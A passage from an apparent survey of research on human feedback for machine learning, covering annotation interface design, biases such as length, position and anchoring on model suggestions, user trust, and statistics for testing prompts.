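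The best matches also have a drawback, since they closely resemble the examples the user has already given. In *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2009) therefore tried showing one summary of the images CueFlik currently accepted and another of those it rejected. The program built each summary one image at a time, choosing an image that was unlike those already in the summary but typical of those still left out. Twenty people used four versions of this overview and the older display of best and worst matches, all showing the same number of images. In the table, a lower rank is better.

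| | Best and worst matches | Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the target images at the end | 223 | 178 |
| Average rank at the model's best point | 149 | 128 |
| Seconds taken to reach the best point | 120 | 108 |
| Seconds spent training after the best point | 56 | 89 |
| Places lost after the best point | 74 | 49 |

The overviews led to better models both at their best point and at the end. The time taken to reach the best point and the places lost afterwards did not differ significantly at the usual level. With either display, people kept training long after they should have stopped. Those with overviews spent an average of 45% of their time making the model worse, and they couldn't see this because the program hid the target images. The variety that helped them find good examples may also have made it harder to judge whether the model was improving, since an overview includes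 images that are less typical.

Two of the four overviews grouped each image with similar-looking ones, so that people could see what the images had in common and label them all at once. The groups made the results worse, with a final average rank of 197 compared with 159 without them, and participants complained about duplicates. When screen space is limited, each near-copy takes the place of an image that might have revealed a mistake.

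### A way back

If people tend to train past the best point, letting them return to it should help. In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) added two features to CueFlik. One let people undo their actions, remove examples and go back to earlier models. The other showed a history of recent models, with each one's top images and a graph of its estimated reliability.

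*Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (2011), a later summary of the CueFlik work, reports that people revised their work in 68% of the tasks that allowed it. They ended up with better models in the same amount of time. One participant compared the version without revision to typing without a backspace key.

People who had the history spent more time and took more actions, but their models were no better overall. The graph seems to have distracted them from the images, and one participant admitted, "I wanted the graph to go up". The graph showed a standard estimate of accuracy, calculated by hiding each training example in turn and checking whether its label can be predicted from the others. Because the user chooses those examples, she can probably raise the estimate by adding easy ones that are similar to those already there.

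An undo button is less useful to an annotator who compares language model responses than to a CueFlik user. The annotator doesn't see a model getting worse, so she has no signal to go back. She could still use the button to fix a slip, or to revise earlier judgments if her standard has changed, as several EvalGen users did with their grades.

### Judging several things together

Suppose two clinicians watch a video of a patient reaching for an object and score the tremor from 0 to 10. One gives it a 4 and the other a 6, perhaps because they see different amounts of tremor or perhaps because the second clinician gives higher scores to everyone. A simple model separates the two:

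score = true severity + the clinician's habit + random error

If the same clinician watches two videos and says which is worse, her scoring habit affects both and cancels out. Comparing the videos also cancels out any upward drift in her scores during a long afternoon, as long as she sees the two close together.

Comparing videos two at a time is slow, however, because ten videos make 45 pairs. In *Setwise Comparison*, Sarkar, Morrison and colleagues (2016) had clinicians order several videos of patients with multiple sclerosis at once, using a tool called SorTable. TrueSkill, an algorithm Microsoft developed to rate video game players from match results, turned the orderings into a position on a single scale for each video. These labels were for Assess MS, a computer vision system. Sarkar and colleagues found that ordering sets was more efficient than comparing pairs and produced more consistent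 labels.

Some of the consistency in rankings comes from the format. A person who judges pairs of videos separately can say that A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Ranking all three together prevents this contradiction, but the ranking may still be wrong.

Sets can also help with the near ties that active learning favours, some of which are too close for people to order reliably. For photographs, one remedy is to ask for a partial order of several varied images, so that the set contains some differences people can see. Liang and Grauman, in *Beyond Comparing Image Pairs*, tested this against rankings established in advance and report that it needed 39% fewer rounds of labelling on average than choosing images passively. But a round with several images probably takes longer than a round with two.

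Designers can group the possible answers as well as the items. Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang (2023), in *Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations*, collected over 18,000 annotations of passages from anti-vaccination websites. Workers marked which concerns each passage raised, from a list with five broad headings, such as "untrustworthy actors", and 19 narrower ones, such as "profit motives". When each worker handled only part of the list, those given related concerns reached an F-score of 0.50, while those given a random selection reached 0.34. Adding a preliminary round to remove passages with nothing relevant raised the first group's score to 0.57.

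These scores compare the workers' answers with labels that three of the researchers had agreed on. The researchers initially disagreed on 45% of the passages, so their labels are careful opinions, not facts. Stureborg and colleagues also found that the layout mattered less when they combined several workers' answers to each passage. This suggests that some of the harm from a bad layout is random error, which a second or third opinion can reduce. Many preference datasets have only one opinion per comparison, so the layout may matter more there.

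### Scores and choices

Besides ranking responses, the annotators for InstructGPT scored each one's overall quality from 1 to 7. The two formats may not always agree, so a response scored 6 could rank below one scored 5.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores and comparisons for the same responses and found that the preferences implied by the two formats disagreed 60% of the time, for both human and language-model annotators. People tended to give higher scores to denser responses, but favoured accuracy when they compared two responses. This may be because a second response exposes errors in the first. Someone who reads that a treaty dates from 1848 may score the answer highly, but if the next answer gives 1884, she knows that at least one of them is wrong.

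The 60% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, two of their choices agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 0.61, so about 39% of pairs would disagree even if the format stayed the same. Ties add to the disagreement, because two responses can both deserve a 6 even when one is slightly better. The best test would repeat each format as well as switch between them, and count only the extra disagreement caused by the switch.

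The feedback format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on comparisons and another on scores. Evaluators preferred the model trained on comparisons when they judged by comparison, but not when they gave scores. A developer who uses the same format to collect feedback and to test the model may therefore overestimate the improvement.

Neither format is always better. Comparisons remove differences in how people use a scale, but they can't show that both responses are terrible. Scores can, provided people use the scale in roughly the same way. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) compared direct scores, rankings built from comparisons, and a hybrid of the two. The hybrid matched the known answers more closely and took annotators much less effort. The study predates current chatbots, but its results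 are a reason to consider combining the two formats.

### Left, right, tie or "can't tell"

When annotators compare two responses side by side, the order can influence their choice. Suppose response A's reward is 1 point higher than response B's, so that annotators should choose A 73% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. Now suppose that appearing on the left adds half a point to a response's apparent reward. Annotators would then choose A 82% of the time when it is on the left and 62% when it is on the right. If A is always on the left, the reward model will learn a gap of 1.5 instead of 1.

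Putting each response on a random side brings the average back to 72%, which is almost right. It also makes the bias easy to measure, because unbiased annotators should choose the left response about half the time. If they choose it in 540 of 1,000 comparisons, chance is an unlikely explanation. Some annotators will still choose the worse response because of its position, though, and those mistakes remain in the data as noise.

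Developers also have to decide whether people may refuse to choose. Shi's table of interfaces includes an early one for training simulated robots, which let annotators pick the left clip, pick the right clip, declare a tie or say that they couldn't tell. The screens for Anthropic's 2022 dataset asked annotators to pick one of two responses.

A tie and a "can't tell" mean different things. An annotator who declares a tie has judged the responses equally good, so training should pull their scores together. An annotator who can't tell has no judgment to report, so the developer should discard the comparison or send it to someone who knows the subject. If the screen has only one button for both, the reward model may learn that two medical answers are equally good because an annotator didn't understand either.

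A standard extension of the Bradley-Terry formula makes room for ties by adding a number θ, which is 1 when ties are impossible and larger when people declare them readily:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With θ at 2, two equally good responses each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third. If A's score is 1 point higher, A wins 58% of the time and the responses tie 27% of the time. An interface without a tie button turns each of those ties into a win for one response or the other.

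When annotators have to choose between two responses that seem equally good, they may pick the longer one or the one on the left. Irrelevant features therefore have the most influence on these pairs, and they can bias the results, whereas choosing at random would only add noise. A tie button removes the need to choose, but tired annotators can use it to avoid reading, so developers need to check whether people who declare many ties also answer unusually fast.

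### What the instructions put first

Written instructions can change the right answer even when everything else on the screen stays the same. OpenAI told the annotators for InstructGPT to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Given the same two responses, an annotator who followed the instructions perfectly could choose one for the training data and the other in the final evaluations. Anyone who combined the two datasets without the instructions would mistake this for inconsistency.

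Good instructions also include a rule for when two goals conflict. In an experiment with a simulated one-legged robot, described below, participants were told to judge clips first by movement to the right, and by height only when two clips were about equal on that. Anyone can apply this rule in the same way. "Choose the more helpful response" leaves each annotator to weigh a friendly tone against a missing detail, which may cause some of the disagreement in preference data. A developer could measure the effect of the wording by randomly giving annotators different instructions for the same responses, though this wouldn't show which wording was best.

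### Length, layout and a confident tone

An annotator can see how long a response is before she has read any of it, and headings and bullet points are almost as quick to notice. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, estimated how much such features affect votes on Chatbot Arena by adding them to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + βx)))

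where x measures how much longer A is than B, and β is the value that voters seem to place on extra length. They found that length had by far the largest effect, ahead of headings, lists and bold type, and some models changed places in the ranking once the formula took style into account.

This doesn't prove that voters like length for its own sake, because r is the general strength of the model, not the quality of the particular response. When a model writes more than usual because a question needs a fuller answer, voters may prefer that answer for its content, but the formula will still count their preference as an effect of length. Separating the effects of length and content requires an experiment that adds words without adding information.

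The evidence about tone comes closer to that standard. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo prompted language models to write either more or less assertively, asked crowd workers to mark the errors, and compared these marks with their own more careful checks. The workers missed factual errors in general and were less likely to notice them when the response sounded assertive. Since their task was to find errors, assertiveness affected their accuracy, not just their taste.

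The style people reward varies by setting. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.17 million answers to questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, ranking each by its votes against other answers to the same question. Answers with more emotional appeal and more memorable wording tended to rank higher, while explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes. Language models asked to write popular answers did almost the opposite, adding more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation.

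Votes also depend on who saw an answer and when, so Zhang and colleagues treat them as signs of engagement rather than direct measures of preference. Someone voting on a story has a different task from someone paid to judge whether an explanation is correct. A developer who mixes the two kinds of feedback could reward both a thorough style and a punchy one without learning which answers are right. Whether trained models exaggerate the preference for length depends on the training as well as the annotators.

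### Splitting responses into claims

Reading two long responses closely takes effort, so people are tempted to judge them by appearance. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that uses GPT-4 to break each response into short claims. For example, it turns a sentence about an actor who has "written and directed two short films" into one claim about writing and another about directing. The interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two responses. Annotators can still read the original text, and they still choose one response at the end.

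The researchers first simulated annotators with different levels of reliability. When reliability was low, judging claims worked better than judging whole responses, so they expected DxHF to help uncertain annotators most. They then had 160 people each make five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display.

| | Ordinary display | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the reference answer | 61.6% | 66.3% |
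| Average extra time per comparison | – | 18 seconds |

The difference of 4.7 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.03). With 800 choices per display, it amounts to about 37 more matches. Among the 138 participants who rated their certainty below 5 out of 5, the gain was 6.4 points (p = 0.006). This fits the researchers' expectation, but 6.4 points in most of the sample is not very different from 4.7 in all of it. Participants rated their certainty after using the displays, so the displays may have affected who counted as uncertain.

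Shi and colleagues define "accuracy" as the percentage of participants' choices that matched the preferences of earlier crowd workers in Anthropic's 2022 dataset. DxHF therefore made participants agree with those workers more often. If the workers had preferred a confident but mistaken response, a participant who noticed the mistake and chose the other response would have been counted as inaccurate.

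The study also used only ten comparisons, so a few that happened to suit the interface could account for much of the gain. The researchers excluded questions that required specialist knowledge and pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words. That was sensible for a first test, but it leaves out two of the situations in which annotators most need help.

A smaller study with 36 people tested the interface with parts removed. The full version matched the reference in 66.7% of choices, the version without lines in 65.7%, and the version without grey text in 63%. Each person made three choices per version, for a total of 108 per version, so the full version had one more match than the version without lines and four more than the version without grey text. Participants rated the full version as the most useful, but the differences in accuracy are too small to show which part matters.

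On these figures, the 18 seconds that DxHF adds are less than the time needed to get the same gain from more annotators. If a developer hired three annotators for each comparison, and each had a 61.6% chance of matching the reference, independently of the others, the majority would match it 67% of the time, about the same as one person with DxHF. But the two extra annotators would normally take more than 18 seconds, because the study excluded people who spent less than ten seconds on a response. The annotators would also tend to make the same mistakes on the same pairs, so the majority would match the reference less often than this calculation suggests.

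Some participants found the extra information distracting on simple comparisons, and one warned that people might analyse the pieces without getting an overall impression. Shi and colleagues accept that the design doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence. A condolence letter, for example, can say all the right things and still be cold. A language model also decides which claims look important, so its errors can influence the annotator, and more directly when the screen suggests a label.

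### Comparing groups of behaviours

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combines several of the ideas above. Its interface shows all of a simulated robot's recent attempts at a task in a circular chart, with similar attempts next to each other. The user selects two groups of short clips herself or accepts a suggestion, removes any clips that don't belong, and says which group is better. Coloured lines show what she has already compared.

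Comparing groups of clips instead of single clips can reduce mistakes because errors in perception partly cancel out. Suppose one clip is truly better than another by 1 point, and a viewer's impression of each clip is off by about 1 point at random. She will choose the better clip 76% of the time. If she compares two groups of four similar clips and her errors are independent, that rises to 92%.

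The system then turns each verdict into pairs of clips for training. If the groups contain five and three clips, it draws five pairs, enough to use every clip at least once. When the researchers used all 15 possible pairs, the robots often got stuck with mediocre behaviour. One reason to use fewer pairs is that a verdict about two groups needn't hold for every pair, since the worst clip in the better group may be worse than the best clip in the other.

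Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning trained a one-legged robot to hop to the right, spending 21 minutes giving feedback with this interface and 21 minutes comparing single clips.

| | Single clips | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1043 |
| Sessions in which this method trained the better robot | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

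On average, participants also produced 86.7% more preferences with groups. Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant, because the sample is so small. If the methods were equally good, groups would still do better in at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time. The error rates should be read with similar caution, since one wrong judgment about two large groups can produce several wrong preferences.

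The paper also reports a 69% improvement with simulated users. The simulated user chose which groups to compare by looking at their true rewards, so it explored better than a real person could. In a second simulation, where every method received the same number of preferences, groups suggested by the algorithm did worse than single clips, and groups chosen by the simulated user did better, though not significantly. Most of the advantage of grouping therefore seems to come from collecting more preferences in the same time, with a possible further benefit from letting people choose the groups.

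Participants rated the group interface as more efficient and useful but harder to use. It would be even harder to use with language models, because a person can watch several hopping robots at once and see which group is falling over, but has to read essays one at a time. The researchers recommend fewer than 200 behaviours per round and say the chart probably wouldn't scale to language models.

### Better answers or only different ones?

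Researchers can show that an interface changes people's answers by randomly assigning participants to different interfaces. To show that it improves the answers, they also need a standard to check them against, and these experiments used very different standards.

| Change to the interface | Standard for comparison | What a difference means |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst matches, overviews or undo in CueFlik | Hidden target images that the researchers chose | The model finds the intended images more or less well |
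| Groups of robot clips | The simulator's true reward | People are right more or less often |
| A more assertive tone | The researchers' own checks for errors | People notice more or fewer errors |
| Related labels together | Labels that three researchers agreed on | People agree more or less with careful readers |
| Responses split into claims | Earlier crowd workers' preferences | People agree more or less with other people |
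| Sets of patient videos instead of pairs | The consistency of the labels | People are more or less consistent, but may be wrong |
| Scores instead of comparisons | The other format | At least one format is misleading, but not which |

The experiments with the most reliable answers mostly involve images and robots, while those on language models often judge feedback against another group's opinion. Developers could narrow this gap by introducing an error into a good response, such as a wrong date or calculation step, and asking annotators to compare it with the original. They would then know which version was correct, and could vary the length, tone or layout of each version separately. The results would apply to factual accuracy but not to every kind of preference, since an interface that helps people find errors might still make them worse judges of a condolence letter.

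## Do people judge correctly what the learner has learned?

CueFlik users often kept training when their models were getting worse, because they couldn't see the decline. A teacher's beliefs about what the learner knows affect when she stops, which mistakes she corrects and whether she accepts the learner's suggestions. If she overestimates the learner, she may stop early, as many people did when they taught price limits, and later accept wrong answers. If she underestimates it, she may waste time on a model that already works or reject suggestions that would have helped.

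Over-trust means relying on a system, or believing in its competence, more than its performance warrants. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes large randomised experiments with non-specialists. Their trust in a model depended on both the accuracy the researchers reported and the accuracy they observed, either of which can mislead them.

### When the percentage looks good

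Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, studied people who build models for their own purposes. They interviewed 14 people with no degree in machine learning, statistics or mathematics, along with ten professional consultants, and collected another 98 accounts through a survey. Most participants were software engineers, but they also included a botanist who wanted to monitor her plants' health and an artist who makes wearable robots.

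Almost all of these non-experts treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success. They adjusted the model until the figure was good enough, and if it stayed low, they changed their goal. None mentioned overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training examples and then fails on new ones. Yang and colleagues found several cases where people started using a model once its accuracy "looked good", unaware of its likely problems.

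A model can be highly accurate and still be useless. Suppose a company receives 1,000 bug reports, of which 50 are urgent. A model that never marks a report as urgent is 95% accurate. A second model finds 40 of the urgent reports, but it misses the other 10 and raises 60 false alarms, so it is only 93% accurate. Someone who looked only at accuracy would choose the first model, even though the company would want the second.

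The percentage also doesn't show what to fix. Most of the non-experts had one strategy for improving a model, which was to add more data, and none had ever removed a feature. When more data didn't help, they turned to more complex models. The consultants started with a simple model and changed one part at a time, so they knew which change had caused a problem. They also checked the data before training and watched the model's performance for weeks after release.

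Stopping at "good enough" can still be sensible. One participant built a detector that recognized household sounds, such as a microwave's ding, but worked well only in his own home. He tested it where he used it and didn't need it to work anywhere else. A company that screens job candidates can't rely on the same reasoning, because next year's applicants may differ from those in its records.

The non-experts in the interviews had no doubts about their models and trusted the results more than their consultants did. The consultants believed the clients' involvement created this trust. To win a client over, they presented the model after every round of changes, and some kept it easy to explain even when that made it perform worse. But Yang and colleagues didn't test the models on new data, so they can't say how often the confidence was misplaced. The consultants may also notice more problems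 because clients pay them to look for flaws.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose, but didn't test, having people choose test cases before they train anything. The software would warn them if the cases were lopsided, for example all members of the category, and would later show the model's answer to each case instead of only a percentage. Choosing tests first makes people state what they expect, but they may overlook the same kind of case in both the tests and the training examples, as the people who photographed spice jars for their phone apps often did.

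### Playing the instrument

People can also judge a model by using it. *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) describes how seven composers, 21 students and a professional cellist did this with Wekinator, the program for building instruments that respond to gestures. Users could move and listen to the result, or run cross-validation, which tests a model on training examples held out from it, like the accuracy estimate in CueFlik's graph.

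The composers never used cross-validation. The students used it about once per task and tried their models by hand nearly five times. The five students who commented on their use of cross-validation treated a high score as reliable evidence of a good model.

The cellist's work shows why it may not be. She used a bow with sensors that measured its movement, position and pressure, and trained classifiers to recognise different aspects of her playing. She tried each new version and rated it from 1 to 10. Fiebrink and colleagues later calculated each version's cross-validation accuracy and compared it with her ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together, and a negative correlation means she tended to give lower ratings to versions with higher accuracy.

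| What the classifier recognised | Correlation between her rating and cross-validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Type of stroke | 0.93 |
| Speed | 0.65 |
| Vertical position of the bow | −0.44 |
| Bow on or off the string | −0.50 |
| Horizontal position of the bow | −0.59 |
| Direction of the bow | −0.74 |

The researchers calculated a correlation for any classifier with at least three versions, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but the reasons for the negative correlations are more informative. In one early training set for horizontal position, every example of one category had the wrong label. The model learned these labels easily, and cross-validation tested it against the same wrong labels, so the score was high. In other tasks, the cellist had probably varied something else along with the movement she wanted to teach, such as which string she was playing, and the model learned to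 recognise that instead. The examples held out for testing had the same flaw. She discovered these problems by playing, corrected them, and rated the final version of each of the four classifiers 10.

Tests of reward models can miss errors in the same way. Developers often test a reward model on comparisons held back from training. If annotators prefer longer responses for their length, they will do so in the held-back comparisons too, and a reward model that has learned this preference will get a high score. Someone who reads the responses that the model ranks highest has a better chance of noticing this preference, just as some of OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

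Trying a model by hand also lets people apply standards that an accuracy percentage doesn't measure. The cellist cared less about mistakes that a human cellist might easily make. She also wanted the prediction to switch cleanly from one part of the bow to the next, and cared less about exactly where it switched. Some of the composers wanted their instruments to surprise them, though surprises would be counted as errors in a measure of accuracy.

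However, a person who tests a model repeatedly learns how to get good results from it. Twelve of the 21 students changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because the model couldn't learn the ones they had planned or because it did something unexpected and useful. Several users compared this to practising a traditional instrument. The comparison is reasonable if the same person will always play the instrument, but another performer would not know which gestures to avoid. A developer who has spent a week with a language model may likewise have learned, without noticing, to phrase requests in ways that work. Her impression of the model then partly reflects her own skill, which new users don't have.

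The cellist didn't always choose easier goals. After training a classifier to distinguish three bow speeds, she tried five. When a classifier kept confusing two bouncing strokes, ricochet and spiccato, she found that her own technique was at fault. She changed how she played spiccato, which improved both the model and the sound.

### What novices misunderstand

The cellist could trace her classifier's confusion to something in her playing. This is harder when the learner is a neural network, which adjusts many internal connections during training. In *How do People Train a Machine?*, Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2021) asked 12 novices to think aloud while teaching a neural network to recognise sketches. The participants used very different strategies, and how much they varied their sketches affected how well the models worked. The order of the sketches mattered too, particularly at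 the start.

Simple changes to a drawing helped people understand the model, while certain properties of neural networks confused them. Someone who adds a handle to a drawing of a cup, and sees the prediction change from "bowl" to "cup", has tested one idea and got a clear answer. The effect of adding a training example is harder to interpret, because a neural network uses many of the same connections for every category, so a new sketch of a cup can change how it classifies a house. A novice who sees the house misclassified may conclude that something is wrong with her drawings of houses and start redrawing them. Sanchez and colleagues had 12 participants, so they could show that people become confused, but not how common each misunderstanding is.

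Better tools can help people find a learner's mistakes. *Where Are My Intelligent Assistants Mistakes* presents a system that guides users through testing a program that sorts their email. Users found significantly more of the program's mistakes this way than when they checked messages however they liked. They assessed an average of 117 messages in ten minutes. In a larger collection, the same ten minutes of effort let the system assess 623 of 1,448 messages, presumably by extending users' judgments to similar ones. The remaining 825 messages were not assessed, and they may have included the most unusual ones.

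### Does correcting a system lower trust in it?

Correcting a system can reduce people's trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed people photographs in which a system had apparently drawn boxes around human faces. Some participants only said whether each result was correct. Others also fixed the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from this. Those who made corrections trusted the system less and underestimated its accuracy, whether its performance improved, declined or stayed the same.

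The researchers suspect that people remember mistakes better when they have to spend time fixing them. But the people who fixed boxes also expected the system to improve, so disappointment could have lowered their opinion of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the two explanations by varying both whether people fixed the boxes and whether they expected the system to update. The 107 participants judged three rounds of 30 photographs, and the system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

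Expecting an update made no significant difference, which counts against disappointment as the explanation. People who fixed boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse than the others did, but the difference was barely significant. Their estimates of its accuracy were not significantly lower (the reported F value of 3.71 corresponds to a p of about 0.057), and neither were their trust ratings. The new experiment also reused data from the 2020 experiment for two of its four groups, so it isn't an independent replication. The evidence that corrections reduce trust is therefore weaker than the first paper's title suggests.

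In the next two experiments, a system labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and showed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the label, and some also edited the list of words. The system was again right 80% of the time, and the researchers had corrupted it so that it treated words such as "hardware" as signs of history. Neither the 144 crowd workers in one experiment nor the 94 students in the other trusted the system less when they gave feedback. Accuracy stayed the same in all three experiments, but participants in these two thought, on average, that it rose from the first round to the last, while people in the experiment with photographs had thought that it fell.

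Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the type of feedback explains the difference. A photograph either has a face in a given place or it doesn't, so redrawing a box feels like fixing a faulty system's mistakes. People can disagree about which words best reveal a passage's subject, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the system one's own view. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why people who only corrected the label kept their trust. Each passage clearly belonged to one subject, so these people were also correcting plain mistakes. Effort may matter more, because choosing between two labels is quicker than drawing a box. The text system also gave reasons for its answers, and the photo system didn't.

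The researchers acknowledge that they didn't vary subjectivity directly. A better test would show everyone the same photographs but make corrections easier for half the participants, for example by letting them click on one of several boxes the software had already drawn. If mistakes are memorable because of the effort of correcting them, those participants should think better of the system.

The findings from the interviews, the musicians and the photographs are easier to reconcile once we compare what people were judging.

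| | Yang and colleagues | Fiebrink and colleagues | Honeycutt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose model was it? | The participant's own | The participant's own | The researchers' |
| Did it learn from the person? | Yes | Yes, usually within seconds | No, though some people expected it to |
| What did people judge? | Whether it was good enough to use | Whether it responded as they wanted | How often it had just been right |
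| Could researchers check the judgment? | No | Only in part | Yes |

Someone can underestimate how often a system was right on the last 30 photographs she saw and still be too confident about how it will perform next month in a setting she hasn't seen. Ownership probably matters too. People who build a model choose its purpose, see it improve and can change the goal when it fails, while the participants with the photographs had to fix someone else's mistakes and never saw any benefit.

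For language models, this suggests that people in different jobs may form different opinions of the same system. Someone who rewrites faulty answers all day mostly sees failures, while a user who asks a few questions and gets fluent replies sees far fewer. If a developer asks both whether the model is ready for release, the difference between their answers may have more to do with their jobs than with the model. None of these studies tested this, but a developer could give both people the same random sample of answers and ask each to estimate how many were correct.

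### Labelling with the answer in view

A labeller sometimes sees the learner's answer before she gives her own. This can save work, because confirming a label is often easier than thinking of one. It can also lead to anchoring, where a value or answer that people see first pulls their later judgment toward it.

*Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (Rosenthal and Dey, 2010) compared the kinds of information a system can provide when it asks for a label. In one study, people labelled their own physical activities. In the other, people sorted strangers' emails into folders and judged whether strangers at work could be interrupted. The researchers compared these answers with what the strangers had reported. In both studies, people were most accurate when the system gave them enough context and showed its prediction, but didn't show how uncertain it was.

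People did better without a warning that the system was unsure, possibly because the warning made them doubt correct predictions as well as wrong ones. The result also depends on the systems studied. Predictions help when they are usually right and the labeller has enough context to notice the wrong ones. Someone sorting a stranger's email without knowing the sender has little reason to reject a plausible folder suggestion.

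Wrong suggestions can be worse than none. In tests with people who decide whether documents contain classified information, a model's correct suggestions improved accuracy. Incorrect suggestions led to more errors on short passages, particularly when the model also gave an explanation. They didn't raise the error rate on full-length documents, perhaps because the rest of the text gave readers more chances to notice the mistake. An explanation can give readers a plausible reason to accept a wrong label, one they might not have thought of themselves.

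Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose annotators each give one of two labels to 1,000 items. Working alone, each annotator is right 80% of the time, on easy and hard items alike. A model is right on 850 items and wrong on 150. When annotators see its suggestions, they correctly label 96% of the items the model gets right, but only 40% of those it gets wrong. Each annotator then labels 816 + 60, or 876, items correctly. That is more than an annotator (800) or the model (850) gets right alone, even though annotators' accuracy on the items the model gets wrong has fallen from 80% to 40%.

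With suggestions, an annotator makes 124 mistakes instead of 200, but 90 of the 124 are the same as the model's. Without suggestions, only 30 of her mistakes are on items that the model also gets wrong.

A developer might try to remove these mistakes by hiring three annotators and taking the majority label. The following results assume that the annotators make mistakes independently.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
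|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by one annotator | 200 | 124 |
| Of these, the same as the model's | 30 | 90 |
| Mistakes in the majority label | 104 | 101 |
| Of these, the same as the model's | 16 | 97 |
| Model's apparent accuracy, judged by one annotator | 71% | 91% |
| Model's apparent accuracy, judged by the majority | 78% | 94% |

With three annotators, the suggestions hardly improve accuracy. Majority voting works when people make different mistakes, but most annotators now follow the model on items it gets wrong, so the vote makes the wrong label more likely. The model also makes almost all of the mistakes that remain in the labels.

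The last two rows show what happens if the developer then uses the labels to evaluate the model, whose true accuracy is 85% throughout. Labels made without suggestions understate that accuracy, because the developer counts the annotators' errors as the model's mistakes. When annotators see suggestions, their labels overstate it, and adding more annotators increases the overstatement. The rates are invented, but the problem will arise whenever people are more likely to give a wrong label after seeing it suggested.

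### Suggestions from language models

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how suggestions from language models affect crowd workers on subjective tasks, where an item can have several plausible labels. Workers who saw the suggestions strongly tended to adopt them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels compared with workers who saw none. The workers with suggestions were no faster, but they reported more confidence in their work. When the researchers used the assisted labels to evaluate language models, the models' measured performance rose significantly.

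Surprisingly, the suggestions saved no time, even though speed is one of the main reasons to offer them. Perhaps reading a suggestion and deciding whether to accept it takes about as long as choosing a label. Greater confidence is not evidence of better labels, because agreement with a second opinion can be reassuring even when both opinions are wrong.

The effect is harder to interpret for subjective tasks than in the example with 1,000 items. Suppose workers call 40% of jokes offensive when they work alone and 25% when they see a model's suggestions. There is no answer key to check which figure is right. The suggestions may have helped workers notice innocent meanings they had missed. But if the developer wants to know what people think of the jokes, the assisted labels don't measure that, because they also reflect the model's suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues warn that this can distort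 model evaluations and later social science research.

Suggestions can still be useful for more factual work. In a test with 54 people, an assistant that recommended a label and narrowed the options to the most probable ones made people faster and more accurate. The benefit was greatest when the right label was among those options. A shortened list can also limit people's choices in a way they may not notice, because they can easily see that a suggestion looks wrong but may not think of an option that is missing.

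The results for subjective labels probably apply to preference comparisons too, at least when annotators see which response a model ranks higher before they choose. This is an inference, because the experiment tested suggested labels, not choices between two responses. Annotators who compare responses also have less to guide them than people who label a single item using a clear definition. If two condolence letters seem about equally good, a note that a model ranks the first higher may be enough to make an annotator choose it.

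Developers can measure how much suggestions influence annotators by asking for a label before showing the suggestion, then recording whether the annotator changes it. This takes longer, but it separates what people thought from what they accepted. A quicker method is to hide the suggestions for a random sample and use only that sample to evaluate the model. With 500 such labels and a true agreement rate of 70%, the estimate will usually fall within about four points of the true rate. Developers could also insert some suggestions that they know are wrong. If annotators accept 60% of these, as in the example, their review provides little protection against errors.

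### Five good outputs

Someone who writes a prompt for a language model also has to judge what the model will do with it. A company might write instructions for a chatbot that answers customers' questions, try a few questions, read the replies and decide that the prompt works. This resembles trying out an instrument in Wekinator, but a language model can receive a far wider range of inputs than an instrument does, and it can give different answers to the same request.

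If a prompt fails on a share f of requests, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all succeed is

(1 − f)ⁿ

A prompt that fails 10% of the time will pass all five of five tests 59% of the time, so five successes don't rule out a serious problem. A common statistical standard is to rule out only the failure rates that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. By that standard, five successes rule out failure rates above about 45%, 30 successes rule out rates above about 10%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%.

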